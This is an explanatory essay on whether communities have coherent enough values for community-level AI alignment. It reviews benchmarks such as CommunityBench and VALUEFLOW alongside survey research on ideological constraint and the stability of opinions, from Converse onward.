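# How coherent are the group values that community-level AI alignment relies on?

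## What does community-level alignment assume about a community's values?

Community-level alignment means training or steering an AI model toward the values of a particular group, such as a nation, a political party, a faith or an online forum. It is one branch of AI alignment, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes as the field that aims to make AI systems work with human intentions and values. These systems are mostly large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. After this training, a model will imitate almost anything, so developers adjust it further. In one common method, they show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and change the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. This method doesn't settle whose preferences should count.

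Developers have usually aligned AI models to a single standard for everybody. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, presents the Model Spec as one public framework for how the company's models should behave. Critics object that such a standard tends to reflect an average person who does not exist. To measure the gap between models and people, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot responses that leaned traditional or secular, or that put security or self-expression first. The researchers then gave the same everyday requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive end, a range that included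 only 41% of the participants' scores.

The opposite extreme is a separate model, or at least a separate adjustment, for each user. This is expensive, and most users leave too little data for it. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, propose the community as a "middle ground" that is small enough to have values of its own and large enough to supply the data.

The survey evidence against a universal standard also counts, to some extent, against community-level alignment. Within each of the five countries, participants' preferences clustered loosely around the balanced middle, but a substantial share fell in every quadrant, from traditional and security-minded to secular and self-expressive. People in Brazil, for example, may differ too much from one another for a single standard to serve them all. Whether a smaller or tighter group avoids this problem is an empirical question that depends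 on how alike its members are.

### From a group of people to a training target

Aligning a model with a group first requires a description of what the group values. This is usually a group value profile, a list of positions or scores that represents the group as a whole. Researchers almost always choose a group, collect its members' survey answers or votes, reduce them to one figure per question or value, and turn the figures into a prompt or training examples.

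Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, spell the steps out. They work with 22 demographic groups in OpinionQA, a collection of opinion-survey questions with the share of each group that chose each answer. A language model first helps to score how strongly every answer supports or opposes a given value, such as security, on a scale from −10 to 10. For each question $q$ and value $v$ they then take the average score of the answers, weighted by how many members of the group chose them:

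$$\hat{I}_{q,v} = \sum_i p_i \, I_v(r_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the group that gave answer $r_i$, and $I_v(r_i)$ is that answer's score. The result is multiplied by a measure of how closely the answers relate to the value, and averaged over all the questions.

Suppose 60 members out of 100 pick an answer that scores +5 on security and 40 pick one that scores −5. The group's score on that question is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. On a second question, 90 pick the +5 answer and 10 the −5 answer, so the group scores 4. If the first question bears closely on security (weight 0.8) and the second only slightly (weight 0.2), each has a weighted score of 0.8, and the group's raw score for security is also 0.8. No member gave an answer that scored near 0.8. The raw score also doesn't show that the first question split the group while the second nearly united it.

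The last step rescales the scores, either to show which values dominate within a group or to compare groups with each other. One version combines each group's score with its rank among the groups. Ranking spreads groups across the whole scale even when their raw scores are close, so this version can exaggerate the differences between two groups' profiles.

Kim and colleagues then write the profile into a prompt and test whether a model can predict the group's most common answer to new questions. Compared with a prompt that only names the group, the profile raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3-32B, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4-32B. So the profile adds some information, but not much. The test uses a modal target, meaning that only the most common answer to each question counts as correct. If a group splits 51% to 49%, a model gets full credit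 for predicting the majority's answer and none for predicting the minority's.

Votes can take the place of surveys. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) gathered more than a million pairs of comments from 187 of Reddit's thousands of forums, called subreddits, where readers vote comments up or down. They treated the comment with more votes as the one the community prefers, and trained a model on the pairs with the subreddit's name placed before each question. Human raters compared its answers with those of a model trained without the names. They judged its answer more likely to win votes 46.5% of the time and the other model's answer more likely 37.1% of the time, with the rest ties. Giving the model the wrong subreddit's name made its answers worse, so the community clearly makes some difference.

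Knowing which community a comment comes from may not help much in predicting its votes. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of two comments had won more votes. Adding the subreddit's name improved its accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, from a baseline in the mid-sixties, where chance is 50%. They suggest, reasonably, that the name is often redundant because the question itself indicates the forum. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 15 subreddits, measuring the chance that a model ranks a highly voted comment above an ordinary one. The best model scored 0.73 when trained on all the forums together and an average of 0.74 when a separate copy was trained for each forum. However, each copy had only about a fifteenth of the data, so the small gap is weak evidence against distinct community tastes.

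The vote-based methods cannot check whether a community's members agree with each other, because Reddit does not reveal who voted for what. Kumar and colleagues write that "we assume homogeneous preferences within each community". *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) uses no votes. It infers a community's norms from the comments the community lets stand, based on the finding that accepted comments cluster together in the numerical space where language models represent meaning. Gerard and Volkova warn that accepting a comment is not the same as endorsing it, and that acceptance reflects the members most able or willing to take part.

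### Three objectives for a model that serves people who disagree

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three purposes a profile can serve, which have since become standard. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

- Overton pluralism asks the model to set out the whole range of reasonable views, here expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, or keeping cars where they are. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the span of opinions that a public regards as acceptable.)
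- Steerable pluralism asks the model to answer faithfully from one specified perspective, for instance that of someone who puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- Distributional pluralism asks the model to give each answer as often as a particular population does, so that if half the residents favour broad expansion, half the model's answers do too.

Community-level alignment usually pursues steerable pluralism with a group as the perspective, and sometimes distributional pluralism with the group as the population. The two differ greatly when the group's members disagree. A distributional target records the share of the group that gives each answer, so it preserves the disagreement on each question, while steering toward the group's view assumes that it has one. Sorensen and colleagues note that when a model is conditioned on a population, it may be unclear what a faithful answer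 would be, and that broad labels risk hiding differences among the people they cover. Wu and Bodhwani think a demographic label is defensible for defining whom to measure, but not for assuming that the group has a canonical viewpoint.

A model can match the share of a community that favours each option and still misrepresent its subgroups. In one of their examples, 80% of one subgroup and 20% of another, equal in size, favour an option. A model that swaps the two figures still reproduces the overall fifty-fifty split.

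### CommunityBench and its premise

Lin and Wei state the assumption behind community-level alignment more plainly than most when they write that people belong to social clusters whose members show "high intra-group value consistency". They give no source for this claim, though they build on common identity and common bond theory, which comes from social psychology and traces a group's cohesion either to identification with the group or to ties between its members. But a group can be cohesive without its members agreeing, as in the many close families that avoid discussing politics.

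Lin and Wei tested 17 models on four tasks, using a benchmark of 12,149 items drawn from 6,919 Reddit communities, with material from December 2020 to September 2025. For each subreddit, the language model GPT-4o condensed the 50 most upvoted posts into a few statements about shared values and outlook, and summarised the style and stance of leading comments. In a typical item, a model receives this profile, a post, and about four real comments to choose from.

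| Task | What the model must do | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference identification | Pick the comment the community prefers | Accuracy | 0.403 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Preference distribution prediction | Estimate how preference divides among the comments | Agreement in ranking (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.168 (Grok-4) |
| Community-consistent generation | Write a reply in the community's manner | Rating from head-to-head comparisons | 812 (DeepSeek-R1) |
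| Community identification | Work out which community produced a pattern of preferences | Accuracy | 0.843 (GPT-4o) |

The best model chose correctly among four comments 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so 40% is not an upper limit. Lin and Wei interpret the result as a limit on what models know about communities, which may be correct. But models would also get this score if many communities had no firm preferences, or if votes depended heavily on luck. Without human scores on the same task, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

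Lin and Wei report the average entropy of the preferences in CommunityBench, which measures how evenly they spread over the options. Entropy would be 0 if all the preference went to one comment and 2 bits if it divided evenly among four. The average is 1.54. (The unit must be bits, since an even four-way split comes to only 1.39 in nats, the main alternative.) A division of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% gives about that figure. On its face, this is a good deal of disagreement for communities assumed to have highly consistent values, and Lin and Wei describe the data as ranging from consensus to pluralistic debate.

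The 1.54 figure is not a refutation, though. Lin and Wei deliberately chose comments of low, middling and high popularity and of differing emotional tone. Mixing popular with unpopular comments makes the shares uneven by design, which lowers entropy, although requiring contrast in tone may raise it. Lin and Wei also had to estimate the upvotes and downvotes, because Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, so 10 votes for and 5 against look the same as 100 for and 95 against. They based their estimates on the net score and the approval ratio of the whole post, then converted the estimated upvotes into shares.

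Even exact counts would not show how many members prefer each comment, because one reader can upvote all four and another may see only the first. Goyal and colleagues list visibility, timing and bandwagon effects among the reasons a Reddit score can differ from what a community values. A comment may also win because it is funnier, without any difference in values. The entropy figure therefore can't establish how much members of a subreddit disagree, or that they agree, so the benchmark provides no support for the premise it is built on.

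The high scores on community identification are weak evidence that communities have distinctive preferences, because most models could identify a community from its subject matter and vocabulary alone. A sourdough forum, for example, is easy to recognise by its topic, whatever its members' preferences. Lin and Wei tested this by hiding the preference data and leaving only the text of the post and comments. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%, though some models relied more on the preferences (GLM-4-32B kept 70%).

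One practical argument for community data does not depend on the premise. Lin and Wei trained a small model on their community preferences and found that it simulated individual survey respondents better than the same kind of model with only a demographic description in its prompt. They also gave a model one of a person's group memberships at a time, then the whole combination. The single-group answers matched the combined answer less than half the time. These are simulated people, so the result is suggestive at most, but it fits the ordinary observation that no one belongs to only one group.

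### Four separate claims

"Consistency" in Lin and Wei's sentence, like "coherence" in general, covers the claims that each member's opinions fit together, that those opinions last, that members agree with each other more than with outsiders, and that the community's combined profile is consistent. Some of these can be true without the others. Each member of a debating society might have an internally consistent, lifelong philosophy that no other member shares. Fans of a new television series might agree about everything this month but no longer hold those opinions next year.

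A profile is supposed to guide a model on questions that nobody asked, so it matters whether people's opinions fit together. If knowing that a person "values security" doesn't help predict their view of immigration or policing, the model has no basis for extending that value to those issues. The political scientist Philip Converse studied this kind of fit in the 1960s, and researchers mostly measure it by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For example, 100 people might answer two yes-or-no questions, with half saying yes to each. If 80 of them give the same answer to both, the correlation is 0.6, and someone who knows a person's first answer can guess the second correctly 80 times in 100. If 60 do, the correlation is 0.2. If 50 do, the correlation is zero, and knowing the first answer doesn't help in guessing the second.

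The same measure can test whether values last if it compares people's answers to the same question at two different times. Kim and colleagues target values rather than everyday preferences because they take values to be enduring. If that is wrong for some group, a model trained on this year's answers is aligned with views that people have since changed, or with answers from people who never had a settled view and responded only because they were asked.

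Agreement within a group needs a different measure, because members can disagree a great deal and still be closer to each other than to outsiders. Lin and Wei may need only this relative closeness. The measure is the share of variance that lies between groups, where variance is the average squared distance of people's answers from the overall mean. Suppose two members of one party rate a policy 5 and 9 out of 10, and two members of another rate it 3 and 7. The party averages are 7 and 5, and the overall mean is 6. The four answers lie 1, 3, 3 and 1 points from that mean, so the variance is (1 + 9 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 5. If everyone gave their party's average, each answer would lie 1 point from the mean and the variance would be 1. The between-group share is 1 out of 5, or 20%. The other 80% of the variance lies between people in the same party, even though the party averages differ by two points.

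*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that a model may match a group's average by representing all its members as a single prototype. Checking the model against group averages alone cannot catch this failure.

A community's combined profile can be inconsistent even if every member's values are consistent. For example, 60% of a group might want lower taxes, 60% more public spending and 60% no new borrowing. Each member could hold at most two of these positions, and so have a workable budget, but a profile made of the group's most common answers would include all three, which conflict.

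## Does a person's opinion on one issue predict their opinion on another?

In the budget example, each member's own views were workable and only the group's combined views were not, but many people hold the contradictory combination themselves. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, noted that American adults who wanted the government to expand welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes.

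Converse used "constraint" to mean how well a person's opinions fit together, and he distinguished static from dynamic constraint. Static constraint is how well you can predict someone's other opinions from one you already know. His example was a person who opposes expanding Social Security, the American state pension. You might guess that this person is a conservative who also opposes nationalising industries and taxing high incomes steeply. The more often such guesses are right across a population, the more constrained its opinions are. Dynamic constraint is how much pressure a person feels to rethink their other opinions when they change one, for example if the same person starts to support expanding Social Security.

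Extending a group's profile to new questions depends on static constraint. Dynamic constraint matters when a community changes its mind on one issue and the developer must work out which other entries in the profile are out of date.

### Why opinions go together

Converse thought that logic accounts for very little constraint. People notice a conflict like the one in the budget example only if they think about all three positions together. He cites an experiment by McGuire, who scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students without telling them that some of the questions were connected. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers contradicted each other less. Thinking about the questions had apparently been enough to reduce the contradictions, and politicians think about politics far more than most voters do.

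Opinions can also be linked psychologically. A broad value or picture of the world, such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, can act as "a sort of glue" for many narrower opinions. Value profiles like those of Kim and colleagues rely on this link when they treat a score on security or tradition as a guide to opinions on particular issues. But people can feel that two opinions must go together when they need not. The Shakers, a religious community, lived plainly and kept apart from the secular world, as the Amish do, but they did not share the Amish distrust of machinery. They prized labour-saving devices and invented a forerunner of the washing machine.

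Converse gave most weight to social sources. People in the same social position often share interests and information, which is enough to make their opinions line up. More importantly, very few people ever work out a wide-ranging set of political ideas. Everyone else receives the ideas from them in packages, learning "what goes with what" but not necessarily why. Converse expected that most Americans of his day had picked up the idea that communists are atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain the connection. The ideas that are packaged together can also change. By the 1960s, the American temperance movement seemed a natural part of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

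If opinions on different issues are linked mostly because people adopt them as packages, the links should be strongest among people who follow politics closely enough to encounter those packages. A profile based on a community's most vocal members could then be more coherent than the other members' opinions.

### Politicians and the public in 1958

To test this, Converse compared 1958 candidates for the United States Congress with a national sample of the public from the same year. Both groups answered similar questions about four domestic issues (employment, federal aid to education, federal housing and fair employment practices) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military involvement abroad and isolationism). He calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated, and how strongly each answer was correlated with party preference.

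| Average coefficient | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The public's opinions on two domestic issues were less closely related to each other than the candidates' opinions on a domestic issue and a foreign one. Graduates and political enthusiasts in the public sample raised its averages, so everyone else's opinions must have been even less closely related.

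For these coefficients, Converse used a measure by the statisticians Goodman and Kruskal, which compares pairs of people, rather than the ordinary correlation used in the previous section. If two members of the public differ on both of two domestic issues, and you guess that the one who is more liberal on the first is also more liberal on the second, a coefficient of 0.23 means you will be right about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. For candidates, whose coefficient is 0.53, you would be right about 77 times.

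Guessing one person's answer is harder. If both questions had been yes-or-no and had split people evenly, 0.23 would correspond to 56 correct guesses in 100, and 0.53 to 64. So one answer did not predict another very well, even among the candidates. A model given many of a person's opinions can predict another more accurately, but only to the extent that each adds information that the others don't.

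The averages also cover pairs of issues that were connected to very different degrees. Among the public, opinions on employment and aid to education had a coefficient of 0.45, while opinions on employment and housing had a coefficient of only 0.08, compared with 0.59 among the candidates. Because Converse averaged the sizes of the coefficients and ignored their direction, his averages don't show where the public combined opinions in the opposite way to the candidates. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to be internationalists, with a coefficient of 0.35, but among the public the coefficient was −0.17. Assuming that voters combined these opinions as the candidates did would have predicted their views less well than assuming no connection.

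Some of this looseness comes from the surveys, since a vague question or a careless answer weakens any correlation. Freeze and Montgomery (2015) argue in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* that researchers have overstated the public's incoherence. But survey noise could explain the gap between voters and politicians only if it affected voters much more, and it can't easily explain why some of the connections ran in opposite directions.

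### Have people become more consistent since then?

The 1950s were a quiet time in American politics, so perhaps the parties gave voters little to learn from. Nie, Verba and Petrocik found much higher correlations between opinions in later surveys and attributed them to the ideological conflicts of the 1960s. But *Ideological Constraint in the Mass Public* (1978) concluded that constraint had probably not risen much, and that the apparent increase came from changes in the survey questions.

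In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) avoided this problem by following each pair of questions separately. They calculated every available correlation between 47 issues in each survey from 1972 to 2004 of the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys. They then used a statistical model to estimate the average trend while allowing each pair to have its own trend.

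Over those three decades, people's opinions became more predictable from their party. The average correlation between an issue and party identification was 0.17, and it grew by 0.05 a decade. On moral issues such as abortion and gay rights, it grew by 0.08 a decade, from almost zero in the early 1970s. But the average correlation between two issues was 0.15 and grew by only 0.02 a decade. Correlations between issues in different policy areas grew no faster than those between issues in the same area. They should have grown faster if people were combining their economic, racial and moral views into a single outlook.

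Party can become a better predictor of people's opinions even when those opinions hardly predict each other any better. Suppose 100 voters have views on taxes and abortion, with 25 holding each of the four possible combinations of liberal and conservative. At first they choose their party for reasons unrelated to either issue. Then the parties move apart, and the 25 who are liberal on both issues become Democrats while the 25 who are conservative on both become Republicans. Each of the two mixed groups splits evenly between the parties. Party now correctly predicts a voter's opinion on either issue 75 times in 100, up from 50. But nobody has changed their opinions, so a voter's view on taxes still doesn't help predict their view on abortion. A profile of the Democrats' most common answers would be liberal on both issues and would fit only half of them.

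Baldassarri and Gelman think that the parties polarised and voters sorted themselves accordingly. In 2004, 40% of respondents called themselves Republicans or leaned that way. Only 6% of respondents were Republicans who also called themselves conservative, opposed abortion, and took conservative positions on affirmative action and health policy. So about 85% of Republicans departed from their party's package on at least one of these points, as did almost 90% of Democrats from theirs. Voters who were wealthy or interested in politics were partial exceptions, and had grown more consistent.

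Several researchers have since found a larger change. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, reports that the share of the electorate constrained by ideology has risen sharply since Converse's time. Kozlowski and Murphy (2021) revisited Baldassarri and Gelman's question and found that people's positions on different issues had become more aligned with each other, as well as with their party. Kozlowski discusses the work in an interview with Grossmann, *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*.

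*Constrained Citizens?* (Hare, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence for a rise. It uses the same election studies from 1980 to 2016, with 15 issues and 24,059 respondents. Its model places every respondent on one hidden left-right line, then estimates, for each issue in each survey, how strongly people's answers depended on their position on that line.

Several of the 15 issues became much more closely tied to the line, and none became less so. Abortion had practically no connection with it in the 1980s, but by 2016 it was tied about as closely as defence spending. Immigration was still only loosely tied to it in 2012, but more closely by 2016. On abortion, the environment and health insurance, the least politically engaged third of respondents in 2016 were about as constrained as the most engaged third had been in the 1980s and 1990s. This looks like good evidence for Converse's packages,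 because nearly all of the growth was among people who could correctly say which party was further left.

Part of the disagreement with Baldassarri and Gelman is a matter of dates, since their data end in 2004. Part of it is also arithmetic. If a single line accounts for everything two issues have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the line:

$$r_{ab} = \lambda_a \lambda_b$$

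Here $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ are the two issues' correlations with the line. If both are 0.4, the issues correlate at 0.16, close to Baldassarri and Gelman's average. If both rise to 0.5, the issues correlate at 0.25. Opinions on an issue can therefore become clearly more ideological and still predict opinions on any other single issue poorly. Hare's 15 items also include people's description of themselves as liberal or conservative, so some of the growth may come from people learning which label suits them.

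Pattison (2025), in *Public Ideological Polarization*, used more recent data, covering eight topics over three decades of the General Social Survey, another repeated survey of Americans. Pattison measures polarisation as the variance of people's answers along the single direction in which they vary most. This equals the total variance multiplied by the share that lies in that direction, so measured polarisation can rise because answers vary more overall or because more of the variance lies in that one direction.

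Suppose answers to two questions each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. The total variance is 2, and 60% of it lies along the main direction, so polarisation is 1.2. If people disagree more on each question, so that both variances rise to 1.5 while the correlation stays at 0.2, polarisation rises to 1.8 (60% of 3). It also rises to 1.8 if the variances stay at 1 and the correlation rises to 0.8 (90% of 2). Only the higher correlation makes it easier to predict one answer from the other.

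Pattison found that polarisation rose on most topics, mainly for the first reason. On free speech and policing, the share lying in one direction sometimes even fell. Race was the main exception, where polarisation rose sharply in the early 2020s entirely because answers lined up. These results do not contradict Hare's, because Pattison measured each topic separately. People's answers to several abortion questions might be no more closely related than before, even though their general view of abortion now better predicts their view of health insurance. Pattison has not yet given margins of error, so the short-lived spikes should be treated with some caution.

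Americans' opinions probably fit together better than they did in 1958, especially among people who know what the parties stand for, but they still don't fit together closely. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, cite an estimate by Freeder, Lenz and Turney that only 20% to 40% of the American public have opinions that are constrained in the static sense, meaning that one opinion predicts another at a given time. They also mention research suggesting that constraint may be higher in other countries, so the American figures may be a poor guide to communities elsewhere.

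### Would more dimensions help?

A single left-right scale may be too crude to describe people's opinions. Someone who is liberal on economics and conservative on morality looks inconsistent on that scale, but consistent if the two subjects are measured separately. If most people are like this, a profile with enough separate values should capture their views.

Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, point out that the reply conflates two questions: how many dimensions the public's opinions have in common, and how much of each person's opinion those dimensions explain. Constraint refers to the second. They compare this to a regression, where the number of variables is separate from the accuracy of the predictions. A population could have two dimensions and high constraint if everybody's economic views followed one dimension and their moral views followed another.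 It could also have one dimension and low constraint if that dimension slightly influenced every opinion and personal circumstances explained the rest. Their example is a fiscal conservative who supports generous unemployment benefits, perhaps after once being out of work.

To find out which description fits, Marble and Tyler estimated models with different numbers of dimensions and tested each one on answers left out when it was built. Leaving answers out matters because a model with more dimensions can always fit the answers it was built from more closely, even if it is only fitting noise. They compared the results with a baseline model that used the popularity of each answer but no information about the individual.

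Adding more dimensions to the one-dimensional model did not improve predictions for either politicians or the public, and sometimes made them worse than the baseline. The one-dimensional model predicted politicians' choices much better than the public's, so the public's opinions also have one dimension but depend on it much less.

Politicians' opinions on one issue predict their opinions on others better than the public's do. This gap seems to reflect a difference between the people themselves rather than the fact that politicians have to vote with their party on bills that its leaders select. Marble and Tyler found that their models did nearly as well with politicians' survey answers as with their recorded votes, and the gap remained when politicians and the public answered comparable questions.

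Other researchers disagree about how much additional dimensions explain. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, for instance, claim that a second dimension nearly doubles the share of people's preferences that ideology explains. But if Marble and Tyler are right, most of what a single left-right score misses in Americans' policy opinions isn't part of a shared structure, so adding more value scores to a group's profile won't recover much of it.

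### When one opinion changes

Converse offered no direct evidence about dynamic constraint, and researchers paid it little attention for decades. Correlations between opinions cannot show whether a change in one leads to a change in another. Everyone in a population might become more favourable to one policy and, as a result, to a second, while the correlation between the two opinions stayed at zero. Opinions might also correlate because people learned them as a package, even if those people feel no need to adjust the rest when one changes.

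Coppock and Green therefore changed people's minds about one issue and checked whether their other opinions also changed. In their main experiment, respondents read one of four real newspaper opinion pieces, or none if they were in the control group. The articles argued for libertarian positions on transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' healthcare and the financial industry, and all four criticized government waste or interference. Everyone then answered four questions on each of the four topics.

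The researchers ran the experiment on 3,001 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and 2,524 from Lucid, a supplier of survey respondents. They also ran it on an elite sample of 2,181 congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and finance workers. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary.

| | Mechanical Turk | Lucid | Elite |
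|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on the same topic | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Correlation between answers on different topics | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Effect of an article on its own topic | 0.42 | 0.245 | 0.22 |
| Effect of an article on the other topics | 0.004 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The articles changed readers' opinions on the topics they covered but had little effect on opinions about other topics. Across all three samples, the average effect on other topics was 1.4% of the effect on the article's own topic, and the margin of error ruled out anything much above 6%. Follow-up surveys ten days and a month later found no delayed change in opinions on the other topics.

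The elite respondents had opinions that were much more closely correlated across topics, as Converse would have predicted, but they showed no more sign of adjusting one opinion to fit another. This result is less certain than the others because the spillover in the elite sample alone could have been as high as 26% of the direct effect.

A person can be consistent even if a change in their opinion on one issue doesn't spill over to another. The article on veterans' healthcare reported that more than 57,000 veterans had waited at least three months for an appointment. A reader could accept this, lose confidence in the agency responsible, and reasonably see no bearing on the flat tax. To address this, Coppock and Green tried more closely connected issues.

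In one of these experiments, 1,087 respondents rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with the claim that employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For half of them, the question specified employers with "deeply held religious convictions". This wording raised agreement by 0.44 points, and by 0.41 in a repeat with 2,954 people. It did not make respondents more sympathetic to religious objections in the next questions, on marriage licences, same-sex marriage and school prayer, although opinions on these subjects were fairly strongly correlated. But probably nobody changed their mind, because the two versions are about different employers. Someone can favour an exemption for religious employers without favouring one for all employers.

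Another experiment, which repeated one by Trump and White, comes closer to a fair test. Respondents saw a graph of American income inequality, and the researchers changed the scale of its vertical axis to make the growth look either slight or dramatic. Compared with the slight version, the dramatic version increased the share of respondents who believed that inequality had grown. The difference was 26 percentage points in the original study and 23 in the repeat. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by 0.18 and 0.07 standard deviations, respectively. Both drops were in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant. Because the graph changed only about a quarter of respondents' beliefs about inequality, any resulting change in their views on fairness would be diluted in the average. The experiments could easily have missed a modest amount of dynamic constraint.

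Coppock and Green also acknowledge that the people who are easiest to persuade may be those whose opinions are least connected. They mention one clear exception from earlier work, in which Broockman and Kalla found that doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed people's views on gay rights. Changing someone's opinion on one subject may therefore change their opinion on a very similar one, but there is little evidence that the change spreads further on its own.

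If even political professionals don't adjust their opinions to fit each other, it is puzzling that those opinions fit so well. One possible explanation is that people adjust their opinions when someone points out a conflict between them. Coppock and Green tested this on people who said they wanted a smaller government with fewer services but also wanted to spend more on education. They pointed out the conflict to a random half of these people, then asked everyone about five other kinds of spending, from pensions to foreign aid. On a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five), those told of the conflict averaged 0.14 and the rest averaged 0.32. A repeat of the experiment found a similar difference, 0.08 against 0.23.

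People can evidently make their opinions more consistent when given a reason to. Party leaders, interest groups and commentators constantly challenge politicians to be consistent, while most voters rarely face such challenges. Coppock and Green offer this only as a hypothesis, but it agrees with Converse's view that the main sources of constraint are social.

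## Do people give the same answer when they are asked again?

Individual voters may be coherent even if opinions are only weakly correlated across the population. People who have never adopted a party's set of positions might combine opinions in personal ways that make sense to them, and a large population of such people would show hardly any correlations. Converse saw a way to test this. If people's opinions mean something to them, they should give much the same answers when they are interviewed again.

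Testing this requires a panel survey, in which the same people answer the same questions at two or more times. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed a sample of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from votes in Congress that about 18 in 20 members would have stayed on the same side, though he had no panel of politicians.

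Some answers were more stable than others. The usual measure is test-retest reliability, the correlation between the answers the same people give to the same question on two occasions. This correlation was far higher for party loyalty than for any policy. Among the policies, it was highest for school desegregation, fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing, and guaranteed employment. It was lower for foreign aid, and lowest for whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Converse thought experts would probably have picked this question as the most ideological of the set. Most people have feelings about jobs and racial groups, but he suspected many had never thought about who should supply electricity before the interview, and wouldn't again until the next one.

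### A stable core and a random remainder

Converse found that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958 did. This doesn't fit a public that was just changing its mind a lot. If each change of mind lasted until the next one, people's answers should have moved further from their starting point as time passed. For example, if the correlation between answers two years apart were 0.4, the correlation over four years should be only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

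He could find only two simple mixtures of people that would produce this pattern. In one, some people deliberately switch sides at every interview, which he dismissed as nonsense. In the other, part of the public has firm opinions that never change, and everyone else answers at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes, meaning answers people make up on the spot because they have no settled opinion.

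Suppose that 30 people in 100 have firm opinions and the other 70 choose between two answers by tossing a coin. At the second interview, the 30 repeat their answers and about 35 of the 70 give the same answer as before by chance, so about 65 people look consistent. That number would be about the same whether the interviews were two years apart or four, because each coin toss is independent of the earlier ones.

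Converse could also test this account. If it is right, the 35 people who switched sides between the first two interviews were all guessing, so their second and third answers should be uncorrelated. The 65 who gave the same answer twice include 30 with firm opinions and 35 who guessed the same way both times, so the correlation among them should be about 30/65, or 0.46. For the question on housing and electric power, Converse's own calculation predicted correlations of 0.00 for the first group and 0.47 for the second. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

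The other questions fitted less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group of people who had really changed their minds. He had picked the housing question in advance as the one most likely to fit. One excellent fit out of eight is striking, but it only modestly supports dividing the whole public so sharply.

Converse called the people with firm opinions on an issue its "issue public". None of the eight issue publics included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than 20%. They also overlapped only loosely, so someone might have firm views on race and none on foreign aid. Among people with firm opinions on both of two issues, those opinions were correlated more like the politicians' than like the general public's. Some of the low constraint in his 1958 figures therefore came from people who had no real opinion on one issue or the other. The loose overlap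 also means that two entries in a group's profile may depend on the firm opinions of different members.

### The measurement-error reply

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead blamed the questions for people's changing answers. Someone who wants public power stations and private housebuilding, for example, has no good way to answer a single question that covers both. They might agree one year and disagree the next without changing their mind about either. This is measurement error, meaning variation that comes from the question or the act of answering it rather than from the opinion.

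The standard model treats each answer $y$ as a true opinion $t$ plus an error $e$ that is unrelated to it:

$$y = t + e$$

The reliability of a question, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in answers that comes from true opinions. Error weakens the correlation between answers on two occasions, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If the question is equally reliable both times, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho \times r_{\text{true}}$$

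If answers given four years apart correlate at 0.43 and half their variance is measurement error, the correlation between the underlying opinions is 0.43 divided by 0.5, or 0.86. The opinions would then be very stable, even though the answers look erratic.

The correction also applies to correlations between different issues. Baldassarri and Gelman's average correlation of 0.15 would rise to 0.35 if both questions had a reliability of 0.43. Opinions on different issues would still be only weakly related, but much more closely than the raw figures suggest.

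The correction requires an estimate of the question's reliability, $\rho$, which researchers can get from three interviews. If true opinions correlate at $s$ from one interview to the next, and changes accumulate, the observed correlation should be $\rho s$ between neighbouring interviews and $\rho s^2$ between the first and third. Dividing the second by the first gives $s$. In Converse's data the two were about equal, so $s$ is about 1. On this model, that implies everyone has a perfectly stable opinion and the questions measure it badly, whereas Converse took the same pattern as evidence that many people had no opinions. Achen concluded from his own estimates that vague questions accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.

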